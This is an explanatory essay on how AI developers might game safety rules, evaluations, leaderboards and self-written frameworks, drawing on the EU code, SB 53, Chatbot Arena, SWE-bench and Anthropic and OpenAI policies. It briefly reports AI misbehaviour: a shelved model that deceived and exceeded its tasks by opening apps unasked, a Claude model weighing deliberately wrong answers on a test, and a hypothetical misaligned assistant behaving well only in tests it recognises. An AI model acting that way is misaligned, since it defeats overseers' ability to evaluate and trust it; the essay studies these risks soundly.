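The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is a voluntary code that developers of systemic-risk models can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers that sign it must complete a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market. Throughout the model's life, they also run lighter tests, often automated, at trigger points that they choose and justify themselves, such as dates or amounts of training compute.

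The developer must send the EU's AI Office an updated report for each of its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip an update if the model's abilities, tendencies and tools haven't changed, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model is no riskier than one already shown to be safe.

Some developers have set their own intervals for testing. Anthropic's first safety framework, from September 2023, called for new tests every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods). In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the three-month interval to six months. In its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of further training.

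A rule based on growth also needs a starting point. Suppose a developer must retest after a fourfold increase in effective compute, and makes three improvements in a row that each triple it. If the developer compares each version only with the previous one, it never has to retest, even though the last version has 27 times the effective compute of the original. Comparing each version with the last one tested would trigger a test after the second improvement, when effective compute has grown ninefold. Anthropic's 2024 framework avoids this problem by using the last comprehensively tested model as the starting point.

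### How long outside evaluators get

Developers who sign the EU code must also use independent outside evaluators. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) notes exceptions for developers that have already shown the model is comparably safe and for those that can't find evaluators after reasonable efforts. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues write in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use private information.

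In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test some new models, compared with several months for earlier ones. OpenAI attributed the shorter schedule to more efficient methods, including automated tests. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, had three weeks with OpenAI's o3 model before its release that month. A company would be gaming its tests if it shortened them so that evaluators would find less, but not necessarily if it only wanted to launch sooner. These reports don't show that OpenAI meant to limit what evaluators found.

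Much of the news in 2026 was about how much access evaluators had. *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in September OpenAI said outside groups could assess its models during training, not just before launch, but named no partner and set no access terms. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, also pledged that embedded evaluators would have the same access as employees. On November 16 the company signed agreements with four outside assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praised the choice of assessors but argued that the agreements fell short of Altman's pledge. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (NPR, 2026) called the pilot much more restrictive than Altman had promised.

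AI companies have also agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. Earlier access would give evaluators more time, but they would be testing an unfinished model and would still need to check the final version.

### What a test before release can miss

A company can use a new model internally for weeks or months before releasing it. In October 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's main conclusion that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase. If so, an unreleased model can help build its successor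 before anyone has completed the test required for release.

Outsiders can check only part of that finding. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help other AI developers. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk.

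The EU code partly covers internal use, because developers must assess risks throughout development and should proceed only if the risks are acceptable. But it requires the full assessment only before the model goes on the market. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a minimum wait before internal use. A developer would file a digital fingerprint of each new version with an auditor, then use that version only for safety testing for a set number of days, starting at 10 and perhaps rising to 90. The developer could continue training during the wait. annawang predicts that if the wait also blocked the next stage of training, developers would have a reason to game the rule by submitting fewer versions for testing.

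Developers can also change what a model can do after its release. An evaluator may find that a model can't complete a cyberattack, and the developer may later add better tools, a longer memory or more computation for each request. If a developer deliberately makes such a change and it materially undermines the original case for the model's safety, the EU code requires the developer to finish a new full assessment before releasing the change. Many small updates could together have that effect even if none does alone, so the developer needs to compare each version with the one it last fully assessed.

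Customers can also add tools without the developer's knowledge. The code therefore requires monitoring after release and free access for a suitable number of outside evaluators. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds and withdraw the finding automatically when those conditions change.

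Some harms take time to appear. A two-week test can't show how a year of daily conversations affects someone's judgment, or whether an agent with a long memory gradually picks up bad habits. Annawang expects more capable models to have more problems that short tests miss, especially when many agents work together or a task takes a long time. These effects resemble late costs in budgets, but they are harder to find because no document lists what an AI model will do after months of use, whereas the date of the estate tax repeal was written in the 2001 law.

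Longer tests are also expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* considers a set of 50 new tasks that would each take a skilled person 32 hours. Having two people attempt each task, to provide a human comparison, would take:

50 tasks × 2 people × 32 hours = 3,200 hours

The human attempts alone could easily cost more than $1 million.

### How much can change in six months

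METR measures progress by time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete half the time. It defines length by how long the task takes a skilled person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the time horizons of leading public models were doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, which mostly involve software. Over the EU code's six-month reporting interval, that gives:

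Growth in six months = 2^(6 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 3.2 times

If the leading model can complete 10-hour tasks when a developer files a report, the leading model six months later would be able to complete tasks of about 32 hours. The first model would still have a 10-hour time horizon if nobody had changed it or given it better tools. The threefold rise compares successive leading models, so it doesn't show that a test of one unchanged model goes out of date at that rate.

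For an unchanged model, a new report every six months might add little, and the code allows the developer to skip it. A new model needs its own assessment before release, even if the developer tested the old one recently. The growth rate matters more for unreleased models and for the safety frameworks that developers use to judge test results. The code requires developers to reassess their frameworks at least once a year, or sooner if they have reason to think one is no longer adequate. At METR's rate, time horizons would grow tenfold in a year, so a framework written for tasks that take a day might have to cover tasks that take two weeks.

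The growth rate seems fairly reliable as a description of METR's tests. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. A change of 10 percent in either direction would mean that horizons grow by a factor of 2.9 to 3.6 in six months. The length of the horizons was much less certain. The analysis also couldn't rule out that the doubling time was biased because more skilled people had attempted the harder tasks.

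It is less clear how well the trend describes ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates on METR's scale with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed on its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the METR trend predicts. A tripled time horizon therefore need not mean that useful work has tripled, and it does not mean that danger has.

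### Private tests on a public leaderboard

The clearest evidence of selective reporting comes from a commercial ranking, not a safety test. On Chatbot Arena, a user enters a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores using a standard statistical model:

Chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) ÷ 400))

A model with a 50-point lead should win about 57 percent of the time. That is a modest advantage, but it can move a model up many places when scores are close.

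In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data from about 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. They also collected 5,800 contests themselves to look for unreleased models under anonymous names. They found that Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard in the months before it released Llama 4, and Google had ten. A developer could test many variants, publish the one with the best score and not disclose the other scores.

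Even identical models would get somewhat different scores because different people vote on them. Singh and colleagues submitted two copies of the same model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. In a simulation, choosing the best of 20 variants raised the expected score by about 50 points.

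LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed much of this. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* says that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit multiple variants if the site had capacity. It also says that the error ranges of the identical models' scores overlapped, so the 17-point difference could easily be chance. LMArena calculates that testing 50 variants would add about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that this advantage would disappear as people kept voting on the released model.

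The two estimates differ mainly because they measure different things. The gain from choosing the best variant depends on how widely the scores vary:

Expected gain from the best of 20 ≈ 1.87 × typical spread of scores

Expected gain from the best of 50 ≈ 2.25 × typical spread of scores

A 50-point gain from 20 variants implies a spread of about 27 points, while an 11-point gain from 50 implies a spread of about 5. LMArena's simulation, described in its technical reply *Feedback on Figure 7*, used identical submissions, so the scores varied only by chance. The larger spread makes sense only if some variants really are better at winning votes. LMArena doesn't consider that a distortion, because helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's purpose. LMArena also criticized the paper's simulation for leaving out the leaderboard's scoring model, though the version Singh and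 colleagues now describe includes it.

LMArena is probably right that luck adds only a little to a score after thousands of votes. But a variant can win more votes without being better at much else. When Singh and colleagues trained a model on more Chatbot Arena data, it won 49.9 percent of comparisons on a related test, up from 23.5 percent, but improved little on other tasks. LMArena objects that the related test has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge instead of human voters. The result still shows that a developer could train for this kind of test without improving a model much in general.

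Meta's Maverick, one of the Llama 4 models, reached second place on the leaderboard, which surprised users because they didn't find it that good. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* reports a possible explanation, that the leaderboard version was "optimized for conversationality" and differed slightly from the one users had. If so, this closely fits the definition of gaming, because the score improved without any improvement in the released product.

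The private tests alone don't prove gaming, since developers need to compare candidates before choosing one to release. But they let developers try several designs, just as confidential preliminary scores let congressional drafters do. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, criticized LMArena's first reply for not addressing the unpublished lower scores. LMArena later promised that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in after release.

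Many of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this. The count of private variants doesn't depend on their simulation. Their claim that large companies received preferential treatment is harder to judge, since LMArena says larger companies submitted more models only because they build more.

### Why OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified

Scores on SWE-bench Verified became misleading for a different reason. The test has 500 programming problems from 12 public software projects. A model receives a description of each problem and has to write a fix that passes automated checks. OpenAI created the set in 2024 by asking experienced engineers to remove faulty problems from an earlier test.

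In February 2026 the company stopped reporting scores on it, for reasons set out in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Engineers reviewed 138 problems that an OpenAI model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4 percent of them, or about 82. Some checks required a particular function name that the problem never mentioned. Others tested for features that nobody had asked the model to write. If a model solved every other problem but none of these 82, its score would be:

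(500 − 82) ÷ 500 ≈ 84%

The best reported score had already reached 80.9 percent.

OpenAI also found contamination, meaning that the models' training data had included test material. It used one model to question three others, made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem. All three could reproduce details of some problems or their original solutions, in some cases word for word. Contamination can raise scores, whereas bad checks lower them by rejecting correct answers. A model that has memorized the original solution may even supply the function name missing from the problem. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible to solve from the descriptions alone.

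Contamination can occur without anyone choosing a flattering result. The problems and solutions came from public websites that many developers use for training data and would have used even if the test had never existed. OpenAI's evidence doesn't show that any company deliberately trained on the answers. By the practical test for gaming, the contamination looks like an accident, although developers that know about it and still advertise the scores have less of an excuse.

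SWE-bench Verified was also used in safety assessment. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) described the ability to complete software engineering tasks independently as a key part of the "medium" risk level for model autonomy in the company's safety framework. The contamination therefore affected a test that developers used to track risk as well as to advertise their models. Chatbot Arena, by contrast, measures which answers people prefer, and the evidence about its private variants concerns only commercial rankings.

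### Low scores and dangerous abilities

Developers usually want high scores on commercial rankings, but they might want low scores on tests of dangerous abilities, because reaching a capability threshold can lead to extra safeguards or a delayed release. On these tests, contamination would tend to make a model look more capable than it is and so encourage caution. Faulty checks would be more dangerous, because they could hide an ability the model has.

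Choosing among private results could have the same effect. Suppose a capability threshold is a 50 percent success rate on a set of hacking tasks, and a model's true rate is exactly 50 percent. Each test run gives an estimate that typically misses by 5 percentage points. If the developer runs ten tests and reports only the lowest result, the expected figure is:

50% − 1.54 × 5 percentage points ≈ 42%

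The model would appear safely below the threshold. The developer could also get a low result in a single run by giving the model poor tools or little time. The leaderboard evidence makes such selection plausible, but it doesn't show that any developer has done this with a safety test.

The EU code addresses part of this risk. Developers must send the AI Office all test results relevant to understanding a model's risks, explain how they tried to bring out its full abilities, and include at least five random samples from each relevant test. They must also allow a safety margin for tests that understate what the model can do and for later improvements. These rules would make a single selected result harder to defend, but the AI Office still depends on the developer to disclose the rest of the results.

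## Checklists and safety frameworks that developers write themselves

The EU's rules on reporting test results are part of a longer list of duties. Such lists require developers to identify risks, set capability thresholds, run tests and apply safeguards, and a regulator or auditor can check the items one by one. But developers usually set the thresholds, pick the tests and design the safeguards themselves, so they have a lot of influence over how hard the list is to satisfy.

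### Who writes the items and who judges them

Independent experts chosen by the European Commission wrote the EU's Code of Practice, after several rounds of comments from developers and others. Its safety and security chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over the model. For each risk, the developer sets its own risk levels, says which safeguards each level needs, and explains why the remaining risk is acceptable. A developer that doesn't sign, such as Meta, must show in another way that it complies with the AI Act. Fines for breaking the act can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

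California's SB 53 lists the topics that a large developer's safety framework must cover, but the developer decides what to promise on each one and doesn't need the state's approval. Anthropic, which endorsed the bill, said developers would face monetary penalties for breaking their frameworks' commitments. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for a company above the law's $500 million threshold. A developer can revise its framework at any time, but must publish any material change and a justification within 30 days.

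Company frameworks predate these laws and, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, served as a foundation for them. The July 8, 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* sets thresholds for weapons, automated research and misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals the developer didn't intend. The company's own experts assess the risks, and its chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is good enough.

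| List | Who writes the items | Who judges them | What follows from failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code, safety and security chapter | Outside experts; developers set their own risk levels | The EU's AI Office | Possible fines under the AI Act |
| SB 53 framework | The developer, on topics set by law | The developer at first; the attorney general can sue | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Anthropic's voluntary policy | Anthropic | Its executives, with outside review in some cases | Criticism, and a delay in some circumstances |

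### Choosing easy tests

A test can miss a dangerous ability if the testers don't try hard to bring it out. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of changes to its policy, which includes a review from October 2024 of the policy's first year. The company admitted there that some tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 10 percent of single attempts. If it gets ten attempts, the chance of at least one success is:

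1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

If the capability threshold were 50 percent, the same model would fall below it when given one attempt and above it when given ten. Anthropic judged that there was a low risk it had badly underestimated its models. It also disclosed the problem, which a company trying to game its tests would be unlikely to do. But a checklist that covered only whether the company had run its tests would not have revealed the problem.

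Tests that are too easy can also work against a developer. According to a blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's best task-based tests of research ability had saturated, meaning models scored so high that the tests could no longer show the models' limits. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence. Once a test saturates, the risk rating depends more on the company's judgment, which is harder for outsiders to check than a score.

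Training can also make a test easy. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that companies report results on alignment benchmarks, which test for things like deception, but that it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to do well on them. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors choose their own measures and would stop companies from shopping for favorable auditors.

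### Describing safeguards without showing that they work

One of Anthropic's main protections against weapons misuse is a set of classifiers, AI models that screen requests and answers. In its August report, the company disclosed a gap in this protection that it had not noticed for eleven months, and raised its assessment of the risk. The gap was an error, not gaming, but during those months the company could have told an inspector in good faith that its classifiers were in place.

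Some audits would not catch such a problem. Anthropic promises that an outside reviewer will check about once a year whether it followed its policy's main procedures, with a focus on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer could confirm that a report came out on time and reached the right people without checking whether the safeguards it described had worked.

California's SB 53 gives developers a different reason to be cautious about what they write. The state can penalize a developer for breaking a promise but not for promising little, so a careful lawyer would keep ambitious promises out of the legally binding document. Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for the law. The company says this framework covers cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage and loss of control, and describes how Anthropic tests for and reduces these risks.

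Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, called this document weaker than the company's voluntary policy and said it had no binding provisions on models that Anthropic uses internally. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the separate framework as necessary for flexibility. Anthropic would probably not have written it without the law, but companies often keep legal filings to what the law requires. Moving a promise out of the binding document to avoid having to keep it would be gaming, but the existence of two documents doesn't prove that Anthropic did this.

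### Revising the list as a threshold approaches

A developer that is about to reach a threshold can also change the threshold or what it requires. Developers have good reasons to revise these documents, since nobody knew in 2023 how to test for many of the risks. The practical test for gaming is whether the developer would have made the same change if the threshold had still been far away. New evidence about a danger, or about how to measure it, is a good reason to change a threshold. Finding that a safeguard is hard to build is a weaker reason, because the danger hasn't changed.

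OpenAI published a new version of its Preparedness Framework on April 15, 2025, the day before it released its o3 model. The new version dropped persuasion as a tracked category of severe risk. Several OpenAI models had been rated "medium" for persuasion, one level below the rating that would have barred their release. OpenAI said it would manage persuasion by other means, including limits on using its products for political campaigning.

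The new version also let OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. The company would first have to judge that relaxing them didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and then announce the change. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, complained that the company had also narrowed a promise to test fine-tuned versions of its models and left this out of its list of changes. The timing makes the removal of persuasion look suspicious. But persuasion is harder to link to a single catastrophic event than a weapon or a cyberattack is, so OpenAI might have dropped it anyway.

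The closest parallel to gaming is Anthropic's change to a footnote in its safety policy on May 14, 2025. The policy's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) security standard was meant to prevent model theft, but it already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state from the threats it covered. The revision excluded sophisticated insiders in general, which Anthropic called a minor change. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied ASL-3. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, objected to the company weakening the standard at the last minute in order to meet it.

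Anthropic may have learned while building the safeguards that they couldn't stop an employee with deep access to its systems, and it was better to say so than to claim otherwise. But that doesn't show that such an employee could do less damage. The change made ASL-3 easier to meet and did nothing to protect the model from theft.

Critics also found that a promise from Anthropic's 2023 policy was missing. The company had committed to defining its ASL-4 tests before it trained models that needed ASL-3. When Opus 4 came out, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* argued that the company may have abandoned this promise. The change appeared in a marked-up copy of the policy, but Anthropic's summary of its revisions didn't highlight it.

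The largest revision came on February 24, 2026. Under earlier versions, Anthropic had committed to pausing development and release if it reached a new level without adequate safeguards. The new policy separates what the company will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following the industry recommendations alone. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic still promises to delay if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of its rivals with a model that can automate research, for as long as it believes it has that lead.

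Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that the change to the policy broke promises that many people had relied on for important decisions. In Anthropic's defense, the old policy had warned that the company might drop commitments that its rivals didn't share. The timing is still awkward, because two weeks earlier Anthropic had said that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, was below an important threshold for automated research, but that this was getting harder to be confident of. Competition was no surprise in 2026, and Anthropic says it rewrote the policy because it expected it might soon have to choose between pausing and keeping up. So it probably would not have made the change if the thresholds had been far away.

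However, the company announced and explained the rewrite, much as the Senate openly changed its baseline in 2025, so it was closer to an open override than to gaming. Whether the rewrite increased the risk depends on what rivals would have done during a pause, which nobody can measure.

Smaller revisions followed. On April 2, Anthropic clarified that its threshold for automated research referred to a doubling in the rate of AI progress, not in researchers' productivity. The policy gives an example in which a normal year brings three times as much computing power and methods that are three times as efficient:

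Normal year = 3 × 3 = 9 times

Year at double the rate = 9 × 9 = 81 times

Productivity could double well before this happens, because twice the research effort doesn't necessarily bring twice the progress. In its clarification, Anthropic therefore chose the reading that a model would reach later. Anthropic says it had always meant this and that readers had pointed out the ambiguity. In May it also revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons to more closely match the danger it was concerned about. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for both risks among the changes since the previous report.

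In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The plausible range in METR's October estimate of the speed-up extended well to either side of a doubling, so even a well-informed outsider couldn't clearly tell which side the company was on. Anthropic had only a modest reason to game this threshold, since the main fixed consequence of crossing it is a mandatory outside review of any heavily redacted risk report.

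### METR's review of the misalignment argument

METR also reviewed the August report's section on misaligned models. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples omitted from the public version suggested that the company's monitoring was weaker than public evidence implied.

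METR based this fairly brief review only on the internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. The criticism is serious even though the two organizations agreed on the level of risk. If a model is safe mainly because it isn't capable enough to do great harm, its more capable successors will be less safe, even if the developer keeps every safeguard on its list. Anthropic's own risk rating had risen from "very low" to "low" since its previous report.

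### OpenAI's decision to shelve a model

Developers sometimes keep their standard when a model falls short. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, cited high levels of deception. The model had also gone beyond its assigned tasks without checking back for instructions.

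In cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI gave up a model that people had expected to be a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks without human help, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. But OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month, so it still had a new model to sell, and it released a later one, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Customers also have little use for an agent that deceives them or opens apps without permission, so OpenAI had commercial as well as safety reasons to cancel the model. A better test of a company's standards would be a model that customers wanted and that was dangerous only to other people. Even so, OpenAI held the model back without an order from a regulator, which is good evidence against the view that tests run by developers never stop a release.

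### Lists and safety cases

Lists have practical advantages. A regulator can compare two developers' answers and see which omitted a risk. An attorney general can prove that a company published no framework or reported an incident late without settling whether its model was dangerous. Small agencies can enforce such rules, and developers know in advance what to do. Cotra writes that companies don't make structured, standardized claims about safety that others could cleanly verify, which is an argument for more uniform lists. But she points out that no settled methods exist for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, so a regulator might not know what to put on the list.

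The alternative is a safety case, which *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) defines as a structured rationale for believing that an AI system is unlikely to cause unacceptable harm. The developer has to show how its evidence supports that conclusion, and evaluators look for any step in the argument that fails.

Kovařík and colleagues show how this works with an invented coding assistant. Before testing, the company thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the assistant is misaligned. It runs 1,000 tests and will release the assistant only if it finds no deliberately insecure code. If a misaligned assistant would write such code in 1 percent of tasks, the chance that it passes every test is:

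0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

A clean result would therefore reduce the chance of misalignment from one in two to about one in 23,000. But this assumes that the assistant behaves the same way in tests as in real use. The table extends the example to a misaligned assistant that can recognize some of the tests and always writes secure code in those.

| Share of tests it recognizes | Tests that provide evidence | Chance of misalignment after a clean result |
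|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | about 0.004% |
| 90% | 100 | 27% |
| All | 0 | 50% |

Every row would satisfy an item such as "the model passed 1,000 safety tests." A safety case would have to state the assumption about whether the model recognizes tests, and an evaluator could then ask for evidence. Kovařík and colleagues cite an actual case in which a Claude model noted that it was facing a test, considered giving wrong answers to stay under a score limit, and then answered correctly.

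Anthropic's recent reports come close to safety cases. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), argued in October 2025 that the risk from the company's models was very low but not fully negligible. Reviews by colleagues and by METR were published with it. The August 2026 report divides its argument about misalignment into eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that the company would probably prevent harm from the kinds of misalignment it knows about. This structure lets a critic accept the conclusion and still say which claims don't support it, as METR did in October 2025.

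METR had done the same with earlier reports. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR agreed that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research, but found the evidence in Anthropic's February report inadequate to establish this. METR relied partly on its own tests and on the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. When METR (2026) reviewed a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the same model, Anthropic gave METR a revised version within three weeks of the original. A checklist could have recorded the right answer each time without revealing the weak reasoning behind it.

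Safety cases take a lot of work to write and check; the August report is 186 pages long. Two developers' arguments may also have so little in common that a regulator can't compare them. Anthropic now prefers arguments to fixed safety levels, but concedes that developers may have very different views of what makes a good argument. It recommends that outside bodies eventually decide which arguments are adequate. A developer could also game a safety case by giving a long, plausible document to a reviewer with little time.

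Much therefore depends on the reviewer. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR isn't, because it lacks independence, staff, and any authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. Anthropic's policy bars reviewers that have a financial interest in the company or whose staff on the review are relatives, partners or housemates of its employees, but it doesn't rule out friendships. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits, based on how much an auditor has to take on trust. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and they say the top two levels aren't yet feasible.

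## Does the argument from budgets to AI hold?

Drafters of bills moved payment dates, added sunsets and delayed costs because those choices improved a score. To predict that AI developers will do something similar, one has to show that the conditions that made gaming worthwhile in budgets also exist in AI. The argument has five premises:

1. The measure omits something that matters.
2. The designer knows the measure in advance.
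3. Changing the design costs less than the burden of the rule.
4. The assessor must accept the design as presented.
5. The omitted cost falls on other people, or arrives later.

If all five premises are true, developers will tend to shape their AI systems, or the tests and documents that describe them, to suit the measure. The conclusion can't be stronger than "tend to" because the premises establish only a motive and an opportunity, and some developers won't act on them.

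Budget scores fit all five premises fairly well. The table shows how well each premise holds for the three kinds of AI rule. The argument is strongest for tests that developers run themselves and weakest for compute thresholds applied to the largest developers.

| Premise | Compute thresholds | Tests before release | Checklists |
|---|---|---|---|
| The measure omits something that matters | True | True | True |
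| The developer knows the measure in advance | True | True for its own tests, less so for outsiders' | True |
| Changing the design costs less than the burden | False for the largest developers, plausible for those near the threshold | True if a bad result would delay release | Usually true, but often with little at stake |
| The assessor must accept the design | False in the EU, true in California | Depends on the evaluator's access | False on paper in the EU, mostly true in California |
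| The omitted cost falls on others or later | Only if the exempt model is dangerous | Mostly true for tests of dangerous abilities | Partly true |

### What the measures leave out

Every practical measure omits something. Gaming depends on whether a designer can change the omitted part without changing the measured part. For example, a bill's drafters can raise its cost in year 11 without changing its ten-year score.

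Compute thresholds have a similar gap. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing threshold rules and finds that all of them base duties on training compute and none on inference, the computation a model uses to answer requests.

A test before release doesn't cover tools and updates added later. A checklist may not cover whether the listed safeguards work, which is how Anthropic's classifiers could be in place yet have a gap for eleven months.

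### What developers know in advance

Compute thresholds are published in rules, so a developer knows them before planning a training run, but they can change. According to National Law Review, California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year and may recommend updates. This review makes it riskier to design a model around one number, but only if legislators adopt changes quickly enough to affect models that developers have already planned.

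Developers know their own tests even better, since they wrote them. But outside evaluators can keep their tasks private, which makes it harder for developers to prepare for a particular question.

The US government's voluntary AI testing framework is an odd case because it is hidden from the public but not necessarily from the companies that take the test. The White House said on August 3 that it had finalized the framework, but it did not disclose the document, the metrics or a start date, as Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. If only the companies know the metrics, they can prepare for the test, while outsiders can't judge whether it was a good one.

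Developers know what a checklist requires, and under California's SB 53 they also write most of the promises the state will judge them on.

### Whether gaming costs less than complying

A developer gains by changing its design when:

Burden avoided > cost of the change + profit lost from a weaker product

A sharp threshold makes this easier to satisfy. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that most risks vary continuously, while thresholds set discrete boundaries. A 1 percent cut in compute hardly changes a model's danger but can remove all the duties. It may even remove the duties in both California and New York, because the two states use the same compute and revenue thresholds, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows.

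But the burden seems small for a large developer. In The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), a think tank estimated the extra cost of complying with a strict draft of the AI Act. For a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, it assumed that five additional employees would spend four months on internal tests:

€483,000 (internal tests) + €138,000 (outside tests) + €360,000 (documentation and quality management) ≈ €981,000

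This was 0.42 percent of the estimated €234 million investment in such a model. For a model with ten times the compute, the share fell to 0.07 percent. Leading models have also become more expensive. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) estimates that individual training programs for this year's leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and that single training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if the trend continues.

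A developer might still make a small cut to a run slightly above the threshold to save €981,000, but would be unlikely to shrink a run five times the threshold for that amount.

The Future Society's estimate leaves out delay, which could matter much more than paperwork. Suppose a model would earn €500 million in its first year, and a legal duty holds up its release by two weeks. If those sales never come back, the developer loses:

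€500 million × 2 ÷ 52 ≈ €19 million

That is about 20 times the estimated cost of compliance. Smaller projects may also have more reason to avoid the rules. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, cite estimates that the AI Act could add as much as 17 percent to the development costs of some AI projects. They study "avoision", a legal term for conduct that obeys the letter of a law but defeats its purpose, which is close to gaming as defined here. They found little documentation of it under the AI Act so far, so they relied partly on examples from other industries. In one, Chrysler designed a 2001 vehicle to count as a light truck because US environmental rules were stricter for passenger cars.

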